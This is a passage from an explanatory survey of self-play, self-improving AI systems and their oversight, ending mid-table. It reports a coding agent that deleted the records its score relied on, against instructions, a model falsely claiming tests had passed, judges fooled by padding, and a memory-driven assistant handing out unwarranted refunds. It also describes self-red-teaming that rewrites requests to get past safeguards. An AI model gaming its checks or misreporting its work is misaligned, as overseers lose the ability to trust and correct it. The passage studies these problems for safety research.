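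The final model won 40.6 per cent of comparisons with the original, a small version of Llama, on a standard test with GPT-4o as judge. This is an improvement, since ties count separately and the original would win only a third of comparisons with itself. A model trained on human-written instructions won 40.9 per cent. Self-play therefore did about as well without those instructions, though it still relied on a reward model that someone else had trained.

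Another way to avoid unreliable judges is to train models on actual games. Kuba and colleagues describe earlier work in which self-play at Adversarial Taboo, a word game, improved a model's reasoning on other tasks, though the model first had to learn from games played by GPT-4 and similar systems. SPIRAL, a 2025 project, used games including tic-tac-toe and a simplified form of poker. The rules decide who wins, so the model has no judge to mislead. But winning at poker is useful only if the skill carries over to other tasks, which researchers have to test separately.

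### A judge that writes its own marking scheme

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses a model as the judge more carefully. The challenger reads a Wikipedia article and sets a task about it, such as writing a summary or a plan. The solver does not see the article and has to search for the information. A frozen copy of the original model reads the article, lists the points a good answer should include, and checks the solver's answer against that list.

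The challenger receives the most reward when the solver's average score is one half. It receives half as much at one quarter or three quarters, and none at zero or one.

Kwan and colleagues trained three models for three rounds each. These are their average scores on eight tests of open-ended work, such as research reports and creative writing:

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | After training on about 9,000 curated prompts |
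|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

Another language model scored these tests, so some of the gain might come from writing in a style that such models rate highly. But the three models also improved by 8 to 14 points on short factual questions, where style should matter much less.

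The team needed two safeguards against specification gaming to get these results. Without a penalty for long answers, the solver wrote longer and longer ones, because the judge tended to give them higher scores. Without a check that each task concerned its article, the challenger learned to set generic tasks unrelated to it.

When Kwan and colleagues froze the challenger in SCOPE, the solver stopped improving after the first round. This is compatible with the finding in Absolute Zero that training the proposer made little difference, because Absolute Zero's untrained proposer still changed along with the solver, while SCOPE's frozen challenger stayed fixed as the solver changed.

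### How long the gains last

SCOPE's scores rose in every round, but two of the three models made most of their gains in the first round. OLMo-3-7B gained 5.1 points, then 2.1, then 0.6. Three rounds are too few to tell whether it was approaching a limit.

In other experiments, the gains stopped. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), two models practised mathematics using their own answers as the answer key. By the third round, the smaller model's average score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger one's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds added little or lowered the scores.

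Yu and colleagues blame mistakes in the models' own answers, which accumulate as each round reuses them. Yudkowsky had expected something like this when he imagined a Go network that learned from its own evaluations with no outside check on who won. Yu and colleagues' experiment had no proposer inventing new tasks, so it does not show that Absolute Zero must stall in the same way. In Absolute Zero, the interpreter checks every answer. Its 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving on Python exercises after 200 training steps, although the 3-billion-parameter model had leveled off.

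A correct answer key does not guarantee useful exercises, though. Yu and colleagues asked several models to invent 1,000 requests each and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. Without examples to start from, DeepSeek-V4 produced the equivalent of 12 kinds and GPT-5.5 about 11. Starting from all 175 requests in an existing collection raised the figure to 29. A proposer without examples may therefore keep producing a few familiar kinds of task, much as KataGo's self-play rarely produced the rings that later defeated it.

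### What misleads a judge

Yu and colleagues also tested how easily a language model misjudges an answer. They chose 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone might lead a judge to prefer the worse answer, with 50 of each kind. They measured how often each judge preferred the better answer, with and without a rubric (a list of specific criteria).

| Judge | Length, no rubric | Length, with rubric | Formatting, no rubric | Formatting, with rubric |
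|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24% | 66% | 40% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30% | 68% | 28% | 74% |
| GPT-5.1 | 62% | 78% | 50% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56% | 76% | 46% | 82% |

Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 did much worse on length than the 50% expected from random choice. With only 50 examples of each kind, small differences between judges mean little. The examples were also designed to mislead the judges, which would probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary answers.

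However, a solver's answers soon stop being ordinary once training begins. If padding an answer raises its score even occasionally, training will make padding more common, and the judge will face more of the cases it handles badly. Rubrics help a great deal, but in a self-play system the judge usually has to write them. Kwan and colleagues found that their judge was limited more by how well it wrote rubrics than by how well it applied them.

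### Safety after self-training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, provide much better evidence on safety than the "uh-oh moment" does. They compared each model the Absolute Zero team had released with the model it started from. They gave both the same harmful requests from several standard test collections and scored the responses with the automated judges that came with those tests. They also asked the code versions to write harmful programs.

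Shao and colleagues found that every Absolute Zero model they tested responded less safely than its starting model. They then repeated the training for 200 steps on two of the models and measured safety every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually over the run, so the difference was not limited to the released versions. The exercises contained nothing openly harmful.

The comparison shows that safety fell during self-training, but not that self-play caused the drop, because fine-tuning on harmless data from people can also weaken a model's safety. To find out whether self-play was responsible, researchers would need to train the same starting models for equally long on human-written exercises.

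Unlike finished chatbots, the models that Absolute Zero started with had not yet learned to follow instructions or refuse harmful ones. So some of the decline may mean that the models became better at answering requests in general, including harmful ones.

That explanation works less well for another system in the same study, SEAgent, which learns to use a computer by setting itself tasks based on its recent failures. After this training, it carried out some harmful instructions that it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites that it had previously avoided.

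Shao and colleagues tried to repair one of the Absolute Zero models with a short period of safety training. This raised its share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below that of the original model.

Absolute Zero also had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Language Self-Play and SCOPE both have one, and a similar penalty kept Diplodocus close to human play in Diplomacy. Adding one to Absolute Zero might slow the loss of safety, and repeating the 200-step run with it would test this using fairly little compute.

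### Drift without any change to the weights

Shao and colleagues found that a model can become less safe through its memory alone. They wrote 40 test cases in which an assistant could consult records of its past actions and the ratings those actions had received, and tested seven leading models. On average, the models chose an action that had received good ratings but harmed the user or the business about 72 per cent of the time, while none did so without the records.

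The researchers wrote those records by hand, so the figure does not show how often the problem would arise in ordinary use. In a separate test, a customer-service assistant built up its own memory over 100 simulated conversations. It behaved steadily for the first 50, then gave a refund to a customer who had no good claim to one. It received a high rating for this and soon began offering refunds far too readily.

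This change was much more sudden than the one in Absolute Zero, and it occurred even though the network was frozen. Telling the models to treat past records only as a reference reduced the share of harmful choices in the 40 cases from 72 to 51 per cent.

### A model that attacks itself

Self-play can also make a model safer if the reward measures safety. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a simple request and rewrites it to get past the defender's safeguards. The defender answers, and separate models judge whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused.

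If the attacker sent only harmful requests, the defender could score well by refusing everything. The attacker therefore also works from harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. One harmful example is a request for a program that deletes government files, and its harmless counterpart is a request for one that reads public government files. When the defender refuses a harmless request, it loses points and the attacker gains them. Each can plan in reasoning that the other does not see.

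Liu and colleagues prove that if this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible request safely. Suppose the judge's score runs from −1 to 1, unsafe answers score below zero, and a plain refusal scores exactly zero. The defender can always refuse, so at equilibrium its average score is at least zero. If its answer to any request scored below zero, the attacker would do better by sending only that request, so the players would not be at an equilibrium.

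The proof assumes the judge is right, since "safe" means only that the judge gives a score of at least zero. It also applies only at the equilibrium, which self-play may never reach, as KataGo's weakness to rings showed.

The measured results are still encouraging. Liu and colleagues trained five models from the Llama and Qwen families and tested them on 14 safety benchmarks. Self-play reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 95 per cent, even in models that had already had ordinary safety training. The defenders were also more robust than models trained on a fixed set of attacks.

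When the researchers trained the attacker against a frozen defender, it settled on a few patterns, such as asking for help with a disinformation campaign, whatever request it started from. With self-play, where the defender kept learning too, its attacks were 17.8 per cent more varied in meaning by one measure.

Training only on the game could make the defender worse at ordinary conversation, so the team could mix in examples of the model's earlier answers. They also penalized the defender for moving too far from the original model.

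Absolute Zero and Self-RedTeam both train a model against itself, but the model became less safe under Absolute Zero and safer under Self-RedTeam. The most likely reason is that Absolute Zero's interpreter checked only whether programs and answers were right, so a model lost no reward for becoming more willing to help with a crime. Self-RedTeam would have penalized such a model whenever the attacker got it to give a harmful answer and the judge recognized the answer as harmful.

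## Systems that change their own learning rule or code

Samuel's checkers program, AlphaGo Zero and Absolute Zero all learned by procedures that people wrote and training did not change. In other work, DeepMind had a computer search for the learning rule itself, another team had a coding program rewrite its own code, and AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. Systems like the last two might get better at improving themselves, which a Go program cannot do however well it plays.

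### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good made the best-known argument about such machines in the 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

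By definition, Good's machine understands machine design better than anyone, so it would not first need a better-informed person to show it how to proceed, as Samuel thought machines do.

The weak step in Good's argument is his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A machine that can design a better one may improve on itself only slightly, and the next improvement may be much harder to find. Good also defines the machine as one that beats people at every intellectual task, but some self-improvement could begin with a system that is good only at programming.

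Researchers now usually call this process recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what counts. Two researchers at METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, note that some people use the term whenever a model's abilities contribute to its own improvement. Others reserve it for cases where this feedback is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or where the model improves without human help.

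### The arithmetic of a feedback loop

Suppose an improvement worth 1 unit helps a system find another worth half a unit, which helps it find one worth a quarter, and so on. The total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., which gets closer and closer to 2 but never passes it. If each gain is $r$ times the last, the total after $n$ rounds is

$$1+r+r^2+\dots+r^{n-1}=\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}\qquad(r\neq 1).$$

When $r$ is between 0 and 1, the total approaches $1/(1-r)$. When $r$ is 1 or more, it has no limit.

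| Size of each gain compared with the last | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | None |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | None |

With rough measurements, a ratio of 0.9 is easy to confuse with one of 1.1 after five rounds, but after 50 rounds the total for 1.1 is more than 100 times the total for 0.9. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point with a "reproduction number", a term from epidemiology. This number measures the strength of the feedback relative to the rate at which further progress gets harder. If it exceeds 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next, possibly before anyone sees progress speed up. Progress can also be rapid when the number is below 1, because people may be adding researchers and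 chips from outside the loop.

Real systems are unlikely to keep the same ratio for 50 rounds. If the easiest improvements come first, the ratio could start above 1 and then fall.

As with Elo ratings, the result also depends on the scale. If performance grows by 10 per cent a round, the ratio of each gain to the previous one is 1.1 in ordinary units but 1 on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the stricter test. They call an acceleration self-sustaining only if AI alone is enough to speed up progress, without growth in the number of researchers, the supply of chips or other outside inputs. Steady growth of 10 per cent a round does not meet this test.

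Some writers use the term "intelligence explosion" only for abilities that reach infinity in a finite time. This can happen in theory if rounds of self-improvement get shorter. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. In practice, training and testing a model take some minimum time, so the rounds would stop getting shorter.

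### A learning rule found by a machine

Tesauro chose both parts of TD-Gammon's learning rule: what to predict and how to learn from the predictions. The 2020 paper *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* presented a method for finding both parts automatically. The paper treated it as an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to basic ideas such as estimating the value of a position.

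Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, took this much further at DeepMind, with David Silver among the authors. Their search had two loops, one inside the other:

1. In the inner loop, many agents practised in many different environments. Each one used the current rule to update its policy and its predictions.
2. In the outer loop, a second learning procedure used the agents' accumulated experience to change the rule, so that agents learning by it would earn more reward.

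People therefore no longer wrote the agents' learning rule. They still chose the environments and rewards, and they wrote the outer procedure, which did not change. Turing's answer that fixed rules govern the changing ones still applies, but the fixed rules are now one level further from the agent's behavior.

One version of the rule, Disco57, came from a search on Atari video games. Oh and colleagues report that agents trained with it scored 13.86 on the standard Atari benchmark, higher than agents trained with any earlier rule designed by people. A score of 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score. The figure averages the middle half of the results so that a few extreme games do not dominate it.

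Because the search used Atari games, other games are a better test of whether the rule works generally. Disco57 also worked on three benchmarks not used in the search: ProcGen, which generates new levels automatically, the survival game Crafter, and the dungeon game NetHack. According to Oh and colleagues, the rule outperformed several of the best existing algorithms on such tests. Disco103, which came from a more varied set of environments, did even better. Variety probably matters for the same reason that KataGo's lack of practice with rings mattered. A search cannot correct a fault in the rule if the fault never lowers the reward in any of the search's environments.

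The discovered rule had the agents make unusual predictions. Oh and colleagues had to study the trained agents to find out what these predictions represented, much as other researchers had to look for chess concepts inside AlphaZero. The predictions turned out to carry information about large upcoming rewards and about how undecided the agent would soon be between its actions.

This system changes its learning procedure, but its gains do not improve its search for learning rules. An agent that becomes excellent at NetHack, for example, gets no better at finding them. Once the search ends, the rule is frozen, and new agents use it just as TD-Gammon used Tesauro's. Using the discovered rule to improve the search would create a loop, but people would have to build it.

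### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine has such a loop. It is named after the Gödel machine, a program Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Nobody can prove this for most useful changes. For example, a tool for running tests might help a coding program that uses one language model but make the same program perform worse with another.

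Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with an experiment. Their system is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. Since the agent is itself made of code, it can work on its own program as it would on any other. It started with just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round then went as follows:

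1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favors agents that score well and have few descendants, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent's logs from past tests go to a language model, which proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes this feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent takes a test of 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough, it goes on to larger sets.
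5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Because of the last rule, the archive branches like a family tree. The line that led to the best agent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, included two agents that scored below their parents and would have been discarded by a system that kept only improvements.

The agents made mostly practical changes. At first, the editing tool could only overwrite a whole file, but a later agent enabled it to replace a single passage. Other agents added repeated attempts at a task and another language model call to choose the best attempt.

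| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench tasks used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| The 50 tasks from Polyglot used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| All of Polyglot, which covers several programming languages | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, using the agent found on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent found on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the tasks used in the search but only 30.7 per cent on the full set. Some drop is expected, because the highest of 80 scores on 50 tasks is usually partly due to luck. The agent found by searching on SWE-bench is better evidence of improvement, because it doubled the starting score on Polyglot even though its search never used Polyglot tasks. The agent found on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score much less.

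### How much of the improvement fed back

Zhang and colleagues tested whether better agents were also better at making improvements by running a version in which the original agent wrote every modification. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off and the full system overtook it, which suggests that the changes helped later agents make further changes. A version with no archive, which always built on the latest agent, also did worse, because one bad change made every later step harder.

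The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout the SWE-bench run, so all the improvement came from using the same model better. The agent's changes also helped with another model. When the researchers switched to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent scored 59.5 per cent, compared with 19.0 for the starting agent. But the agent could not have produced the new model itself. Zhang and colleagues say an agent could in principle rewrite the code that trains its model, but they did not try this because of the expense. Even without retraining the model, one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

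The agents also could not change the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. Later researchers have started to change them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive whole branches of the family tree are. This is relevant to the original system's assumption that an agent that codes well will also be good at improving itself. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the systems Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

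### Changing the score instead of the behavior

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to address false reports by the language model. With very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a program's tests and that they had all passed, when it had not run them. The researchers scored agents on how well they prevented these reports, with 2 as a perfect score.

One agent scored 1.67 by solving part of the problem. Another scored 2 after only two modifications, without solving any of it. The check relied on records that the agent's own code produced, and this agent had removed them despite an instruction to leave them alone. The researchers had hidden the checking code, and they found that agents gamed the score more often when that code was visible to them.

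This is a more direct form of specification gaming than the box surfing in hide-and-seek, where the seekers could not edit their simulator. The coding agent could edit part of what its score depended on, and later agents would have inherited the change because each one starts as a copy of its parent.

The archive records every change and the agent that made it, so the fault was fairly easy to trace. The researchers also ran all the agents in isolated environments with time limits, and they report no harmful or malicious behavior. They suggest that a future system might include a part that it cannot modify, which could evaluate and stop the rest. The experiment supports this suggestion, because the false score came from a part of the measurement that the agent could access. But a protected check would still miss anything its designers forgot to measure.

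### AI systems that do AI research

AI companies run a much larger loop, in which models help with the research that produces their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that public benchmarks cannot show how much this speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Most of the figures are therefore self-reported.

The material below comes from Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* and OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in August and September 2026.

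| What the company measured | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February, 26% in August | Anthropic |
| Share in which Claude leads or collaborates | Over 90% | Anthropic |
| Share in which Claude works with no human involvement | None | Anthropic |
| Speed of Anthropic's research | Significantly faster with AI, but probably not twice as fast | Anthropic |
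| Agents' working time at OpenAI for each workday of human labor | 3.1 workdays in mid-August | OpenAI |
| Successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours in which a person had to step in | Over half | OpenAI |

In Anthropic's index, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The jump from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is large, but the figure does not measure how much faster research is moving. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74 per cent of the time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace this way would require Claude to do half the work instantly. Claude also saves time on tasks where it only collaborates, but the index does not measure how much. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* noted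 that Anthropic did not make clear how close it thinks it is to a model that can build its successor alone.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and agents do very little high-level planning.

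The figure of 3.1 workdays counts how long the agents run. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, it shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than such measures suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of people's time. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since January 2025, but they had much more computing power by then, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

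Evidence from outside the companies is scarcer and less dramatic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers an earlier Anthropic report, from February. METR questioned Anthropic's use of staff surveys, because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their own work. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI could do all of it.

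METR has also tested AI agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already made the training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements, averaging about 4.4 per cent each. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record, and The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work for each further 1 per cent of speedup, though it considers this figure very uncertain. The contest is a hard test because people had already found most of the easy improvements.

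*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent in this situation to a robot that helps someone pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it soon runs out of apples, however fast it picks. A taller robot would find more, so when one model runs out of improvements, its successor may still find others.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

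Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the whole loop by multiplying three quantities:

$$\text{return to research}\times\text{research effort gained from ability}\times\text{ability gained from efficiency}>1.$$

If the product exceeds 1, progress in AI would keep speeding up without more people or chips.

The return to research is how fast results grow relative to effort. By one estimate, algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so training to a given level of ability takes about a third as much computing as it did the year before. The inputs to research have also roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. The measure of ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. This score rises by about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7.

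The remaining quantity is how much one more point on the index adds to research effort. Nobody has measured it well, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be for the product to reach about 1. Each point would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive, since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1.

They then roughly estimate the real figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since said in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. If the whole fourfold gain came from those 16 points, each point added about 9 per cent to productivity, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. At 15 per cent a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

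By the earlier arithmetic, 9 per cent gives a ratio of a little under 0.6. One extra point of ability would eventually lead to slightly more than half a point more, then to about a third of a point, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. The boost would be substantial but not self-sustaining.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, and they describe the calculation as very rough. Small changes to it can alter the answer in both directions:

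- They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the real gain was twofold, each point added only about 4 per cent.
- The 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, and they think the effect has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 points, each of those added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold.
- Their paper also lists an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. With that figure and no other changes, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be strong enough.
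- OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than before, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

The conclusion is therefore a reasonable best guess, but a little new evidence could overturn it. The authors ask companies to publish what they spend on researchers, experiments and AI labor, which would settle some of these points.

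Even if the product rises above 1, it may not stay there. Suppose training a model takes 100 hours, divided equally between two processes, and AI can speed up only one of them. Making that process almost instant would still leave 50 hours, so training would become twice as fast and then stop improving. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. A shortage of chips for experiments could have the same effect, since faster researchers would wait longer for their results. In METR's note, two of the authors say the evidence for any one of these limits is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

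### Improvement without a fixed winner

In self-play, the rules of the game determine whether a new version is better, and AlphaGo Zero could not change what counted as winning. Likewise, the scoring in each Atari game was fixed during the search for a learning rule.

AI research has no such measure. A benchmark can show that a new model solves more programming tasks, but people also want the model to be honest, safe and useful for work the benchmark doesn't cover. In Absolute Zero, the interpreter graded every answer accurately, and the models still became less safe. In a loop where each model helps build the next, a fault of that kind could affect several generations before anyone noticed. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make such faults worse and make the system's code harder for people to understand.

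Cunningham and colleagues think that self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities than in broad ones. It would probably occur in work that a computer can check easily, such as software, mathematics and games, while messier fields would progress more slowly. Judging whether a powerful model is safe is one of the messier tasks, and faster progress would leave people less time to do it. Good's condition that the machine be docile is especially hard to test, because a machine that was not docile might still give convincing advice about how to control it.

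## Oversight of systems that keep learning

Samuel could read his program's weights off a printout and restore an earlier set by hand, so holding him responsible for what it did seemed fair. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that this stops being fair once a machine changes its own rules of behavior. Regulators have since distinguished fixed programs from learning ones in rules for medical devices and for AI systems sold in the European Union. In 2026, AI companies also began proposing rules that would apply during training, before a model has any users.

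### The responsibility gap

Society normally holds a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what the machine does. Matthias thought this was fair only if that person could predict and control its behavior. The maker of a learning machine, such as one based on a neural network, cannot in principle predict what it will do after it has learned more, so Matthias concluded that nobody could rightly blame the maker or hold them liable. He thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society would face harm for which no one was responsible. Wiener had raised a different concern, that people may understand a learning machine too late to correct it.

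But people can be at fault without foreseeing exactly what will go wrong. An owner who lets a dog run loose in a playground is to blame because they know dogs bite, even if they cannot predict when. Facebook's researchers did not predict that their bargaining agents would feign interest in worthless items. After that experiment and the hide-and-seek one, though, anyone who trains a system only to raise a score should expect some unintended strategies, and each published case makes it harder for later developers to claim they did not know.

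The law can also make a company pay for harm without proof that it was at fault, as it often does with defective products. This compensates the victim but does not settle whether anyone deserves blame. Blame is only one part of responsibility, and a company may also have a duty to explain what happened, answer to the public, and prevent the same harm from recurring. The philosopher Daniel Tigard went further in 2021 and denied that the responsibility gap exists, because he considers moral responsibility flexible enough to cover new technology.

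These replies weaken Matthias's conclusion more than his premise. A maker who cannot predict a system's behavior may still owe compensation and an explanation for the harm it causes, but has trouble preventing that harm. Regulators have mostly addressed this problem by requiring makers to decide in advance how a system may change.

### Locked and adaptive medical software

In April 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper that divided medical software into two types. A locked algorithm gives the same result for the same input until its maker releases a new version. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning from patients' data while in use. Its output may therefore differ over time from the output the FDA originally cleared, as the legal news site JD Supra explained.

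Under the existing rules, a maker needed a new review for any change that significantly affected safety or performance. Software that changed every week could never have kept up. The FDA therefore proposed that makers submit two documents with their first application. One would describe the changes they expected, and the other would explain how they would make and test them. Mulero (2019), in *FDA Proposes Regulatory Framework for AI- and Machine Learning-Driven SaMD*, reported that the agency might use a "focused review" in some cases instead of starting again. (SaMD stands for "software as a medical device".)

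The paper created no rules. According to Covington's *FDA Outlines Proposed Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Software* (2019), the FDA acknowledged that it might need new powers from Congress to carry out the whole proposal. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA authority to approve planned changes, and two years later the agency issued final guidance on what it now calls predetermined change control plans. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

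It is hard to find out how many FDA-authorized medical devices learn in use. Hogan Lovells' *An intelligent approach for regulating medical device AI* (2019) reported that, as of April 2019, the FDA had authorized only locked algorithms, which do not learn in use. The agency's public list of AI-enabled devices had passed 1,000 entries by 2025, but it does not show whether each one is locked or adaptive. Counting approved change control plans would not give the number of adaptive devices either, because a maker can use a plan to retrain a locked program in its own offices. The adaptive devices that prompted the 2019 paper may still be rare.

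### One change approved in advance, and one that needs review

Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its FDA-approved plan lets it retrain the software on scans from new hospitals and release the new version without asking the FDA again, if that version does at least as well as the current one on 2,000 test scans. Of these scans, 400 show bleeding, and 50 of those 400 came from an old model of scanner.

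| Version | Bleeds missed, out of 400 | False alarms, out of 1,600 | Bleeds missed on old scanners, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version, which sets the limits | 40 | 240 | 5 |
| Retrained version A | 32 | 192 | 4 |
| Retrained version B | 30 | 200 | 12 |

The company can release version A immediately. Version B misses the fewest bleeds overall, but it is much worse on the old scanners, so the company has to keep version A or try again.

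Now suppose the company wants the software to detect strokes caused by blood clots as well. Akin Gump's *FDA's AI White Paper* (2019) noted that the FDA distinguished between changes to software's performance, its inputs, and its intended use. Looking for clots is a new use, and the plan covers only bleeding, so the company needs a new review no matter how well the software finds clots.

The plan works much like the match that each new AlphaGo Zero network had to win before it replaced the old one. A bad version can pass such a test by luck. A version that misses 12 per cent of bleeds has about a one-in-eight chance of missing no more than 40 in a fresh set of 400 bleeds. If the company tries 10 such versions, each on new scans, the chance that at least one passes is nearly three in four. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts or requires a second test of any version that passes.

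Software that learned continuously would be harder to test. If 100 hospitals each had a copy that learned from its own patients, there would soon be 100 different programs to test. The tests would have to run automatically, and someone would have to collect reliable diagnoses at every hospital to test against.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system partly as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that it can learn and so change while in use. Because the definition uses the word "may", it can also cover a system that no longer learns. The Act's heaviest duties depend mainly on what a system is for. A program that decides who can get a loan, for example, usually counts as high-risk whether or not it still learns.

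Article 15 adds a duty for developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. They must remove or reduce the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its future inputs.

Suppose a bank's program approves loans only in districts where it estimates that at least 90 per cent of borrowers repay. In one district, 3 of the first 20 borrowers default, so the estimate is 85 per cent and the program stops lending there. If the true rate is 95 per cent, the estimate will stay too low, because the program gets no more data from the district. The bank could correct it by approving a small random share of the applications that the program would refuse. If 200 more people from the district borrowed and 10 defaulted, the estimate would rise to about 94 per cent and ordinary lending could resume. For a similar reason, DeepMind added random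 noise to AlphaGo Zero's search.

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it has to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires the provider to repeat this assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, however, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the original technical documents. This is close to the FDA's approach, but for most stand-alone high-risk systems the provider carries out the assessment itself. The provider can therefore end up judging both the plan and whether later changes stayed within it.

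None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ basic arithmetic operations, whether or not the model learns in use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the Act and a Californian law, names self-improvement as one possible cause of losing control over a model.

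### Thresholds for automated AI research

Several of the companies that build these models also have safety policies in which they set thresholds for how much of AI research a model can do and promise extra precautions when a model reaches them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such thresholds, High and Critical. Google DeepMind and Anthropic published comparable thresholds the same year.

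| Company and date | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Promised response |
|---|---|---|---|
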